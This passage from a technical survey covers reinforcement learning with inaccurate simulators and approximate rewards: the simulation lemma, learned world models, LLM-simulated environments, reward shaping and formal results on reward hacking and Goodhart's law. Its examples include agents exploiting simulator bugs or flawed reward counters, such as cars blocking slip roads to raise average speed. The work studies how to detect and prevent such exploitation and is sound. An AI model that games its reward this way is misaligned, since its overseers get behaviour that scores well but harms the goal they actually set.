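The expected bias cannot be negative, because the policy that is best on the drawn simulators scores at least as high on them as any policy fixed in advance, and the score of a policy fixed in advance is correct on average. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected bias never grows as the number of simulators $n$ increases. In the example, it falls from 2 with one simulator to 1 with two and about 0.16 with a hundred.

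The result concerns averages over random draws, so a particular simulator may still score its best policy too low, for instance if all its cartons are too heavy. But a training algorithm cannot distinguish a better way of sorting from a fault that raises the score. If a programming error lets simulated cartons pass through the side of the bin, and throwing them at the side is quicker than lifting them over it, training will favour throwing.

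*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some such conflict is almost unavoidable. It calls two transition models exploitable if one ranks policy A above policy B and the other ranks B above A. The result applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy and all small variations of it. If neither model gives every policy in the set the same value, then either both models rank the policies identically or the models are exploitable. The proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its value under each model. If some change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, the two models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must agree.

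The theorem does not show that training will find a reversed pair or that the pair will matter. The paper therefore also asks when every reversal is small, meaning that the two models never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ each. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\delta = e_P/2$, this holds whenever the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

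With $e_P = 0.01$, an engineer who accepts reversals of up to 1 can plan about 15 steps ahead. When planning 100 steps ahead, as in the earlier example, reversals can reach 33.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a program that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and replans after every step. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the program's predicted and actual returns differed little.

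An inaccurate simulator can also have the same optimal policy as the real environment. If the simulated belt stands still for a tenth of the time whatever the arm does, every value computed in the simulator is wrong, but working carefully may still be the best policy. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) therefore proposes adjusting a simulator to improve the real performance of the policies it produces, even if its predictions get worse.

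### Resetting and tree search

Engineers can return a simulator to an earlier state as often as they like, but they cannot do this with the real belt. This removes some of the obstacles to learning from ordinary data. For example, a learner can return to the same context and draw several outcomes to tell whether the reward is random or fixed. It can then check realizability in the regression problem, which it could not do with ordinary data.

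Resetting also makes tree search possible. Before each move, the search runs the simulator forward from the current state many times, trying different actions, and picks the one with the best results. This is usually too slow for live use, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the search's choices.

However, *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* points out that "the current state" depends on the boundary. The easiest way to reset a computer game is to copy the machine's memory, including the random number generator. This reset uses boundary 0, so every run from that copy gets the same random numbers. The alternative is to repeat the observations and actions so far but let the random numbers differ.

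Suppose a parcel is equally likely to slide down the left or the right chute. An arm that waits in the middle catches 70 per cent of parcels, and an arm that commits to one side catches every parcel on that side and none on the other. A tree search that copies the machine's memory finds out in advance where the parcel will go, so it always picks the correct side and catches every parcel. A network trained on the search's demonstrations sees only the screen, so it cannot tell which chute the parcel will take. It learns to go left half the time and right half the time, and catches 50 per cent. Waiting in the middle would be the network's best strategy, but the demonstrations never include it.

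As in Jiang's example of imitation learning, giving successful demonstrations more weight does not help, because they all succeed. A search that drew new random numbers for each run would choose the middle, and the network could learn from it.

### The reward channel that a simulator leaves out

The lemma assumes that the real and simulated environments have the same states. But the simulated parcel belt has no camera, so the tilt that was the best policy on the real belt earns no reward in the simulator and wastes ten steps.

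Training in the simulator therefore never rewards the arm for tilting the camera, and testing there cannot show that tilting the real one would increase its reward. If the engineers freeze the policy before moving it to the real belt, the arm will probably keep sorting. An arm that continues to learn there may bump the camera while exploring and learn that tilting it increases reward, in which case the simulator has only delayed the problem. To study tampering in simulation, researchers have to include the reward channel in the simulated world, as Kumar and colleagues did with REALab.

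A simulator learned from records of the real belt might contain the incentive to tilt the camera, but only if the camera moved during recording. Otherwise the simulator's estimate of the reward for tilting has no data behind it and could be too high or too low.

### Agents trained in learned world models

A world model is a simulator that a program learns from recorded experience. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) measured how a policy performs after training for a long time only in such a model. The game was a battle between two teams of five heroes, with 206 units in all and up to 6,000 time steps. The policy controlled one team in games of 1,400 steps simulated by the model, and Kieto then tested it in the real environment against the program supplied with the game.

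The lemma suggests that this should fail. If each step lost just 0.5 per cent of the overlap between the real and imagined distributions, the lemma would guarantee less than 0.1 per cent of it after 1,400 steps. The first policies indeed won no real games. The world model also awarded experience points too generously. Longer imagined games, a reward for winning and a smaller reward for gaining those points raised the share of real games won to 33.7 per cent.

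Further training then made the policy worse. In repeated attempts, it rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. The policy was learning to stop fighting because the world model rewarded staying safe and collecting experience. No measurement inside the model tracked the collapse. Imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, compared with 0.84 for real kills.

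The final policy's style matched the world model's strengths and weaknesses. Kieto started the model and the real game from the same states, took the same actions in both, and compared what happened.

| Event | Count in the world model relative to the real game | Trained policy in real games | Supplied program in real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | Destroys 9.95 towers per game | Destroys 6.2 |
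| Hero dies | 0.42 | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 deaths per kill |
| Hero is stunned | 0.17 | 7% of kills follow a stun | 26% |
| Hero is healed | 0.91, mostly at the wrong moment | 0.13 allies reached per heal | 0.83 |

Heroes survived too easily in the model, and the policy took too many risks with them in the real game. Stuns rarely worked in the model, and the policy seldom used them to set up a kill. Kieto regards the link between the model's errors and the policy's behaviour as an inference, because nobody has yet corrected one type of event and checked whether the matching behaviour changes. The policy also cast abilities about as often as the supplied program did, even though the model registered twice as many casts as really occurred.

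Robot world models have a similar weakness. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a published model on 484 action sequences that had failed in simulation. The model predicted success for 79 per cent of them, and its ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance. Such models learn mostly from successful demonstrations and seldom see what would have happened if a different action had been taken from the same starting point.

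World models can be unreliable for evaluating policies. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared policies' success rates in world models with their success rates in a conventional simulator. Two world models overestimated success, most of all for the weaker policies, which made the gap between good and bad policies look smaller than it was. A world model corrected for physical accuracy agreed more closely with the simulator.

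### Environments simulated by language models

Researchers who train language models to use software also choose between real and simulated environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict the exact output of a computer terminal. Another model can then learn by sending commands to the simulated terminal. The paper distinguishes this from learning on a live terminal or search engine.

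Some simulators have to invent results that are missing from their reference data. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) instructs the simulating model to look for a matching result in a reference conversation and to generate a reasonable one if there is no match. Models fine-tuned on data from this simulator scored higher on average than GPT-4 across the paper's benchmarks, so invented results can still be useful for training.

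Invented answers may also contradict each other. A simulated shop might list an item as in stock, then return a result for the same item saying that it doesn't exist. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) found that such randomness makes the learning signal inconsistent, since the same action in the same situation can lead to different returns. The paper addresses this by including earlier requests and answers in the simulator's instructions, so that later answers can match earlier ones. In MDP terms, the simulator's past answers become part of the state.

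*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) goes further by compiling a reference book from logs of the real system, which the simulating model uses along with a record of what has happened so far. When the agent's actions were replayed in the real environment, they remained valid more often. Replaying actions is a more direct test than asking whether the simulated answers look plausible.

A language model used as a simulator may get the consequences of an action wrong, and therefore the reward too. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents trained in such a simulator optimise for corrupted rewards. It measures how reliably language models reproduce specified rules, but notes that environments with unstated rules need separate tests.

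### Randomised simulators and real robots

The two bracketed terms in the regret formula provide a way to compare remedies. A remedy can make the simulator less likely to overrate the chosen policy, or less likely to underrate the best one.

Randomised simulators mainly address overrating. Engineers vary the masses, friction and delays during training, so a policy has to work in many slightly different worlds. Each world may be as inaccurate as before, and the simulation lemma still applies to each, but a fault that appears in only a few of them contributes little to the policy's average score.

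Muratore and colleagues used the bias to decide when to stop training. They compare a candidate policy with the best policy they can find for a fresh set of simulators, and continue training until the estimated gap is small enough. They tested the method on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. The policies transferred to both without real data or further training.

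The guarantee assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If no simulated carton ever sticks to its neighbour, varying the friction will not prepare the arm for sticky cartons. Variety can also reduce the reward. In the grip example, a policy that works for both surfaces earns 8, while one tuned to the correct surface would earn 10. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless credits deliberately wrong but varied simulators with dramatic progress in transferring policies to robots.

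Two balancing machines are a narrow test. Many results on learned world models come from games or other simulations, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that these results do not capture the constraints of real robots.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another approach penalises the policy for entering situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. MOReL, for example, sends the simulated agent to a dead end whenever a transition is too uncertain. If the dead end is worth no more than any real outcome and the model is accurate everywhere else, the simulator cannot overestimate a policy's value. The second bracket in the regret formula is then zero or negative.

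The penalty also makes the first bracket larger. Suppose a new way of sorting earns 1.2 per step, but each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a situation missing from the data. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its true value is 12. If those situations are treated as a dead end worth 0, its penalised value is only $1.2/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95)$, or about 8.3, so the robot keeps its old method, which is worth 10.

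The penalty also depends on detecting where the model's predictions are unreliable. Low ratings alone do not show that this is happening, because a model can give them to successes and failures alike. On another group of tasks, the published model that Xu and colleagues tested predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also predicted failure for almost every successful attempt.

### Adding real data

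The simplest way to use real data is to mix it with simulated data. If both sets cover the same states and actions and half the transitions come from the simulator, the learner in effect trains in an environment whose transition probabilities are the average of the real and simulated ones. The transition error in the first example falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and its contribution to the lemma's bound falls from 49.5 to about 24.8. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce the error further.

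Hemo and colleagues combined real and simulated data to estimate the value of a policy for a humanoid robot. Mixing the two gave the most accurate estimates when real data were scarcest, but as real data increased, a mixture with 80 per cent weight on simulated data did worse than real data alone.

Their alternative uses the simulator only to correct for an unrepresentative real sample. Suppose the parcel arm succeeds in 62 per cent of 50 real attempts. The simulator predicts 75 per cent from the same 50 starting positions, but 70 per cent over a million typical positions. The 50 positions were apparently 5 points easier than usual, so the corrected estimate is 57 per cent. If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels.

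Hemo and colleagues apply this correction to the errors that a value function learns from. They prove that the simulator's faults then affect the variance of the updates but don't bias them, provided the learner knows how often each state and action occurs in the two datasets. In practice, a trained classifier has to estimate this. The corrected estimates beat mixing the two datasets without correction once there were more than about 2,000 real samples.

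In tests on improving policies for walking robots, the method was about as good as its competitors when the simulators were fairly accurate. In the least accurate simulators, it was the best on one robot and tied for best on another. However, the "real" robots in these tests were also simulated, with different physical settings. The method also requires engineers to know the real robot's full state so that they can reset the simulator to it.

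Real data can also improve the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from how the simulator is trained, because the lemma is already tight. The regret formula suggests collecting data in the states that the chosen policy visits.

Kieto did this by continually retraining the world model on the newest policy's real games. On those games, the original model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred, although it predicted the correct rate on its training data. Retraining reduced this ratio to 1.16. To isolate the effect of retraining, Kieto froze both versions of the model and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy won 49.0 per cent of real games after training in the original model and 58.2 per cent after training in the retrained one.

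Kieto stopped the collapses with two further changes, removing the penalty for dying and adding a penalty for moving too far from the policy with the best record in real games. The final policy won 70.2 per cent of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the supplied program also won none from that side when it played against itself.

Xu and colleagues improved robot world models by training them on deliberate failures. They took successful demonstrations, changed the actions partway through, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered actions to see whether they failed. After retraining, the share of failures that the model rated as successes fell from about 80 per cent to 30 per cent, although it also misjudged somewhat more of the successes. Models trained on the altered demonstrations distinguished successes from failures much better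 than models trained on the same amount of data from ordinary failed attempts.

On a physical arm that picked up and placed a cup, a model trained only on successes made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failures. With the altered demonstrations, it did so for 10. In simulation, however, better predictions did not produce better policies. Task success averaged 96.6 per cent after the repair and 96.8 per cent after the same amount of ordinary training.

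The simulator was supposed to reduce the need for real data, but Kieto's project still used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. That many trials are practical for a computer game but not for most robots.

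## How an approximate reward function biases behaviour

Training can go wrong even in a perfectly accurate simulator if the implemented reward differs from the true one. Some differences do no harm, and the harm from others depends on where the two rewards differ and which policies the agent can find.

### Harmless changes to the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another harmless change. Engineers often speed up learning with shaping, which means adding small rewards for progress. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

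$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, all the potentials cancel except the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big] = -\Phi(S_0).$$

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy receives the same extra amount.

Suppose the parcel robot holds a heavy carton three positions away from the bin. Delivering it takes three steps, earns 1 point and ends the task. To encourage progress, the engineers add 0.5 for every step that brings the carton closer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delivering the carton is worth about 2.17 in total, with 0.81 from the delivery and about 1.36 from the progress bonuses. But moving the carton forward and back forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.81)$, or about 2.63, because the arm receives the bonus on every second step and no penalty for moving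 back.

The engineers can fix this by using a potential of $-0.5$ times the distance to the bin. Both policies then collect exactly 1.5 from shaping, and delivery earns 0.81 more in total. The potential has to be zero where the task ends, as it is here, or the arm could gain reward by choosing when or where to finish.

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than scaling and potential-based shaping can make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner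 with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose estimates of $q_*$ start at the potential. Such shaping therefore gives the learner a better or worse first guess without changing its goal.

### What a small error can cost

Suppose the implemented reward is wrong by at most $e$ in every state and for every action. The simulation lemma, with no transition error, then limits the error in any policy's value to $e/(1-\gamma)$ and the regret to twice that:

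$$v_{\pi_*} - v_{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the regret is at most 2, and it can reach 2. If two ways of sorting truly earn 0.6 and 0.4 per step, but the counter scores both at 0.5, the learner may settle on the worse one. It then loses 0.2 per step, which adds up to 2 with discounting.

Theorists still use this kind of assumption, for example in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The parcel robot's camera is off by one point whenever it counts a crushed parcel. With $e = 1$ the bound is 20, which is useless when perfect sorting is worth 10.

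### Rewards learned from data

Engineers often train a model to predict the true reward from examples that people have scored. This training reduces the average error on the examples, which is a much weaker guarantee than a small error everywhere. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, relate the two. If $L$ is the mean squared error on the training examples, the error in a policy's average reward is at most

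$$C(\pi)\sqrt{L}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}.$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the situations the policy produces, $D_\pi$, differ from those in the training data, $D_{\text{train}}$. $C(\pi)^2$ is the ratio of a situation's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data, averaged over the situations the policy produces.

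Suppose a reward model is perfect except in one situation, which it scores 1 point too high and which makes up one in 10,000 training examples. Its root mean squared error is then 0.01. For a policy that encounters this situation as rarely as the data do, $C(\pi) = 1$ and the bound is 0.01. For a policy that is always in this situation, $C(\pi) = 100$ and the bound is 1, which is exactly how much the model overestimates that policy's reward. Training on the learned reward favours the second policy because it always receives the extra point.

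More examples of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy moves further from the original data with each update, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited examples. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, proved a limit for one-step problems that applies to every learning method. For any method there is a problem in which the expected regret is at least

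$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C \log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the best candidate reward function, $C$ measures how thinly the data cover some actions, and $N$ is the number of scored examples. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the first does not. The result holds when $C\varepsilon$ is small compared with $R_{\max}^2$.

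Lee and colleagues also describe an error that a learner can remove. If afternoon glare adds the same amount to the score of every action the arm might take, it cannot change which action is best, but it can distort a model fitted to the scores. Fitting the model to the differences between scores for two actions in the same situation cancels the effect of the glare. However, the learner then does not use the absolute scores, and it may do worse if the data contain few comparisons between the actions that matter.

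One can also choose more carefully which examples to score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers training with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the policy from which training started. If $r$ is the implemented reward and $h$ the true one, the regret, with the penalty included, satisfies

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\, K\, \operatorname{Var}_\rho(h - r).$$

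A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, and $\rho$ is the distribution of the scored examples. Gradually changing the reward from $r$ to $h$ gives a range of policies, and $K$ is the largest factor by which any of them makes an outcome more common than it is in $\rho$. The variance appears because a constant error causes no loss. The bound is a reason for engineers to collect scores for the outcomes that optimised policies will produce, as well as those the present policy produces.

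### The selection effect

Even errors that average zero lead a learner to overestimate the option it picks when it picks the one with the highest score. Muratore and colleagues showed this for randomly drawn simulators, and it also happens with rewards. Suppose several ways of sorting are equally good, and each one's score has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score then overstates that option's value by the expected value of the largest error.

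| Number of options | Average error of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The amount keeps growing, though slowly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the rate for large numbers of options as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

If the options also differ in quality, part of the apparent gain is real. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real fraction of the gain is, on average, quality's share of the variance in scores. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of one unit, the best-scoring of 1,000 options is expected to score 4.6 units above average but to be only 2.3 units better. Choosing from more options still improves the result in this case, but it also widens the gap between apparent and real quality.

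This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) recounts David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the law into four variants. In the regressional variant, selection favours noise as well as quality, as above. In the extremal variant, a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. In the causal variant, someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. In the adversarial variant, an optimiser deliberately looks for the gap between the measure and the goal.

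### A camera that misses damage

The parcel robot's counter can be wrong even without noise. Suppose the engineers have fixed the jams, so the arm can now sort up to two parcels per step. When it sorts more than one per step, it throws them, and some break. The camera cannot detect the damage, so it counts every parcel, including the broken ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are as follows.

| Parcels per step | Share damaged | Value in implemented reward | Value in true reward |
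|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 15 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 20 | 8 |

As training speeds up the arm, the count and the true value both rise at first. Beyond 1.5 parcels per step, the count keeps rising while the true value falls, and the policy with the best count has a lower true value than careful sorting. An engineer who compared the two rewards only while the arm was slow would find that they agreed perfectly.

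*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must put too little effort into those that are not measured.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strict standard for judging in advance whether a reward is safe to optimise. Two reward functions are hackable under this standard if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as the parcel count and the true reward do for working at 1.5 and at 2 parcels per step. If the arm's motors could not exceed one parcel per step, the same two rewards would be unhackable on the speeds in the table.

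Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the implemented reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preferences, even though it ignores the kitchen.

The implemented reward is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half of the time, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time. The implemented reward is higher for the first policy (0.5 against 0.4), although the true reward is higher for the second (1.4 against 0.5).

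Skalse and colleagues prove that any set containing a policy and all small variations of it includes two policies where switching from one to the other raises the approximate reward but lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* generalises this result with a theorem about inaccurate transition models.

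The proof is short if policies can make a random choice at the start of a run. If the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise can match any value in between. Suppose another policy matches the mixture with $\lambda = 0.4$ in true reward but the mixture with $\lambda = 0.6$ in implemented reward. The mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ then earns more true reward than that policy but less implemented reward, which contradicts the assumption. Each policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rankings are identical.

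Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the implemented reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because these sets also contain small variations of policies. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a non-constant partner that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition: the lists of how often each policy takes each action in each state, treated as points, must not all lie on one line. Along a line a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so two rewards that both vary rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders. The corrected theorem guarantees only that an unhackable partner exists, and the reward that engineers wrote may be a different one.

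Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find it. The definition also counts behaviour that earns a low implemented reward but a high true reward, which optimisation will probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues mention experiments on hand-made rewards in which optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings, so hackable rewards do not always cause harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) weakens the definition by applying it to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward, and proves that its repair can make the rewards unhackable on that pair.

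### The geometry of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward often rises before it falls when an agent optimises an approximate reward. The paper represents a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each policy is therefore a point, each reward function is a direction, and optimising means moving as far as possible in that direction. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

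Training on an approximate reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Let $x$ be the arm's speed and $y$ its care, and let the true reward be $x + y$ while the implemented reward is $x$. An untrained arm at $x = 1$, $y = 3$ wastes many movements, so it can speed up to $x = 2$ without becoming less careful, which raises its true reward from 4 to 5. At that point it reaches the limit of what is possible, and each further unit of speed requires giving up two units of care. Because the implemented reward counts only speed, training continues to $x = 3.5$, $y = 0$, and the true reward falls to 3.5.

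The directions of the two rewards in this drawing are 45 degrees apart. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after discarding any part of the reward that no policy can influence. Scaling a reward or applying potential-based shaping then leaves it at an angle of zero to the original, which means that the two rank all policies identically. If the angle between the true reward and the training reward is less than 90 degrees and training starts away from the edges, the true reward rises at first. Each time training reaches a new edge, it changes direction, and the true reward may start to fall.

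This suggests a rule for stopping. If the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$, training should stop before the first step from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ for which

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|\tilde R\|.$$

Here $\tilde J$ is the return in implemented reward, $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi_i$, and $\|\tilde R\|$ is the size of the implemented reward after discarding the part that policies can't influence. In the drawing, the implemented reward rises by 1 per unit of distance until the edge and by about 0.45 per unit along it. With $\theta = 45°$ the threshold is about 0.71, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is highest.

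The rule guards against every true reward within the angle, so it can make the agent stop when continuing would be better. If the true reward were $x + 0.2y$, for example, continuing along the edge would have raised it.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimising an approximate reward affects the true reward in small grid worlds, random MDPs and decision trees. They generated pairs of random reward functions and blended them in different proportions to produce implemented rewards at various distances from the true one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Engineers do not choose reward functions at random, so the 19.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often real projects fail.

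The guarantee requires an upper bound on the angle. If the engineers underestimate the angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They also need the occupancy measure, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

Limiting the agent's abilities can have a similar effect to stopping early. An arm that cannot exceed 1.5 parcels per step does best in the table when it maximises the flawed count. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version of this in its own model. Unless the implemented reward carries an astronomical amount of information about the true one, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising the implemented reward. But with any positive amount of information, some implemented reward improves on the present situation if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

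### Staying near a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that engineers choose a reward because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. In one of their experiments, autonomous cars help to regulate traffic around a motorway, and the true reward is higher when everyone's journeys are shorter. Average speed is a sensible substitute because, in normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When trained to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the slip roads. This kept traffic on the motorway moving freely, but drivers stuck behind the blocking cars never reached their destinations.

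Their definition makes this precise. An implemented reward is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions of a reference policy $\pi_0$. Hacking occurs if optimising it produces a policy with less true reward than $\pi_0$. They prove that for any policy $\pi$ that never does anything $\pi_0$ would never do,

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

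Here $J$ and $\tilde J$ are the average true and implemented reward per step, with later steps discounted, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the rewards' standard deviations under $\pi_0$. Each $\mu$ is an occupancy measure scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the new policy improves the implemented reward by 3 standard deviations. If its divergence from the reference policy is 4, the true reward has improved by at least $(3 - 1.2)/0.8$, or 2.25 standard deviations. If the divergence is 100, the bound allows the true reward to have fallen by up to 3.75 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the square root of the divergence during training.

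Engineers who train language models usually penalise a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action choices. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which something has become more common, whereas $\chi^2$ averages the factor itself, minus one. Something that has become 1,000 times as common therefore counts as about 6.9 in the KL divergence and 999 in $\chi^2$. Comparing only actions is also risky in long tasks, because small changes can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step took patients far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

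They compared the penalties in several simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward from five runs.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Implemented reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
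| Best penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Penalties on occupancy did best in all four tasks, although in the pandemic task they recovered only a small part of the possible improvement. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. An engineer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess the strength or estimate the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition using robust optimisation, a family of methods that optimise for the worst case allowed by their assumptions.

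### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward occasionally contains enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the implemented reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

Suppose the chance that the parcel counter overcounts by more than $x$ is $1/x^2$ under the reference policy, perhaps because of an unusual reflection. An error of 1,000 then has a one-in-a-million chance. A policy that triggers it 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average count by 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Triggering an error of a million once in 100,000 attempts also raises the average by 10, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. A policy that triggers ever rarer and larger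 errors can therefore get arbitrarily high implemented reward with almost no penalty and without sorting any better.

If the error followed a standard normal distribution instead, an overcount of 1,000 would be so improbable that triggering it 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They consider independence unrealistic. The negative result does not assume independence, but it shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. A bounded reward rules out these policies, so the engineers could cap the count at two parcels per step. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails.

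*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any particular learning method. If the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. For a normally distributed goal $G$ and error $\xi$, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, selecting only cases whose measured score exceeds a high threshold $m$ gives an average goal of about

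$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G + \xi > m] \;\approx\; \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

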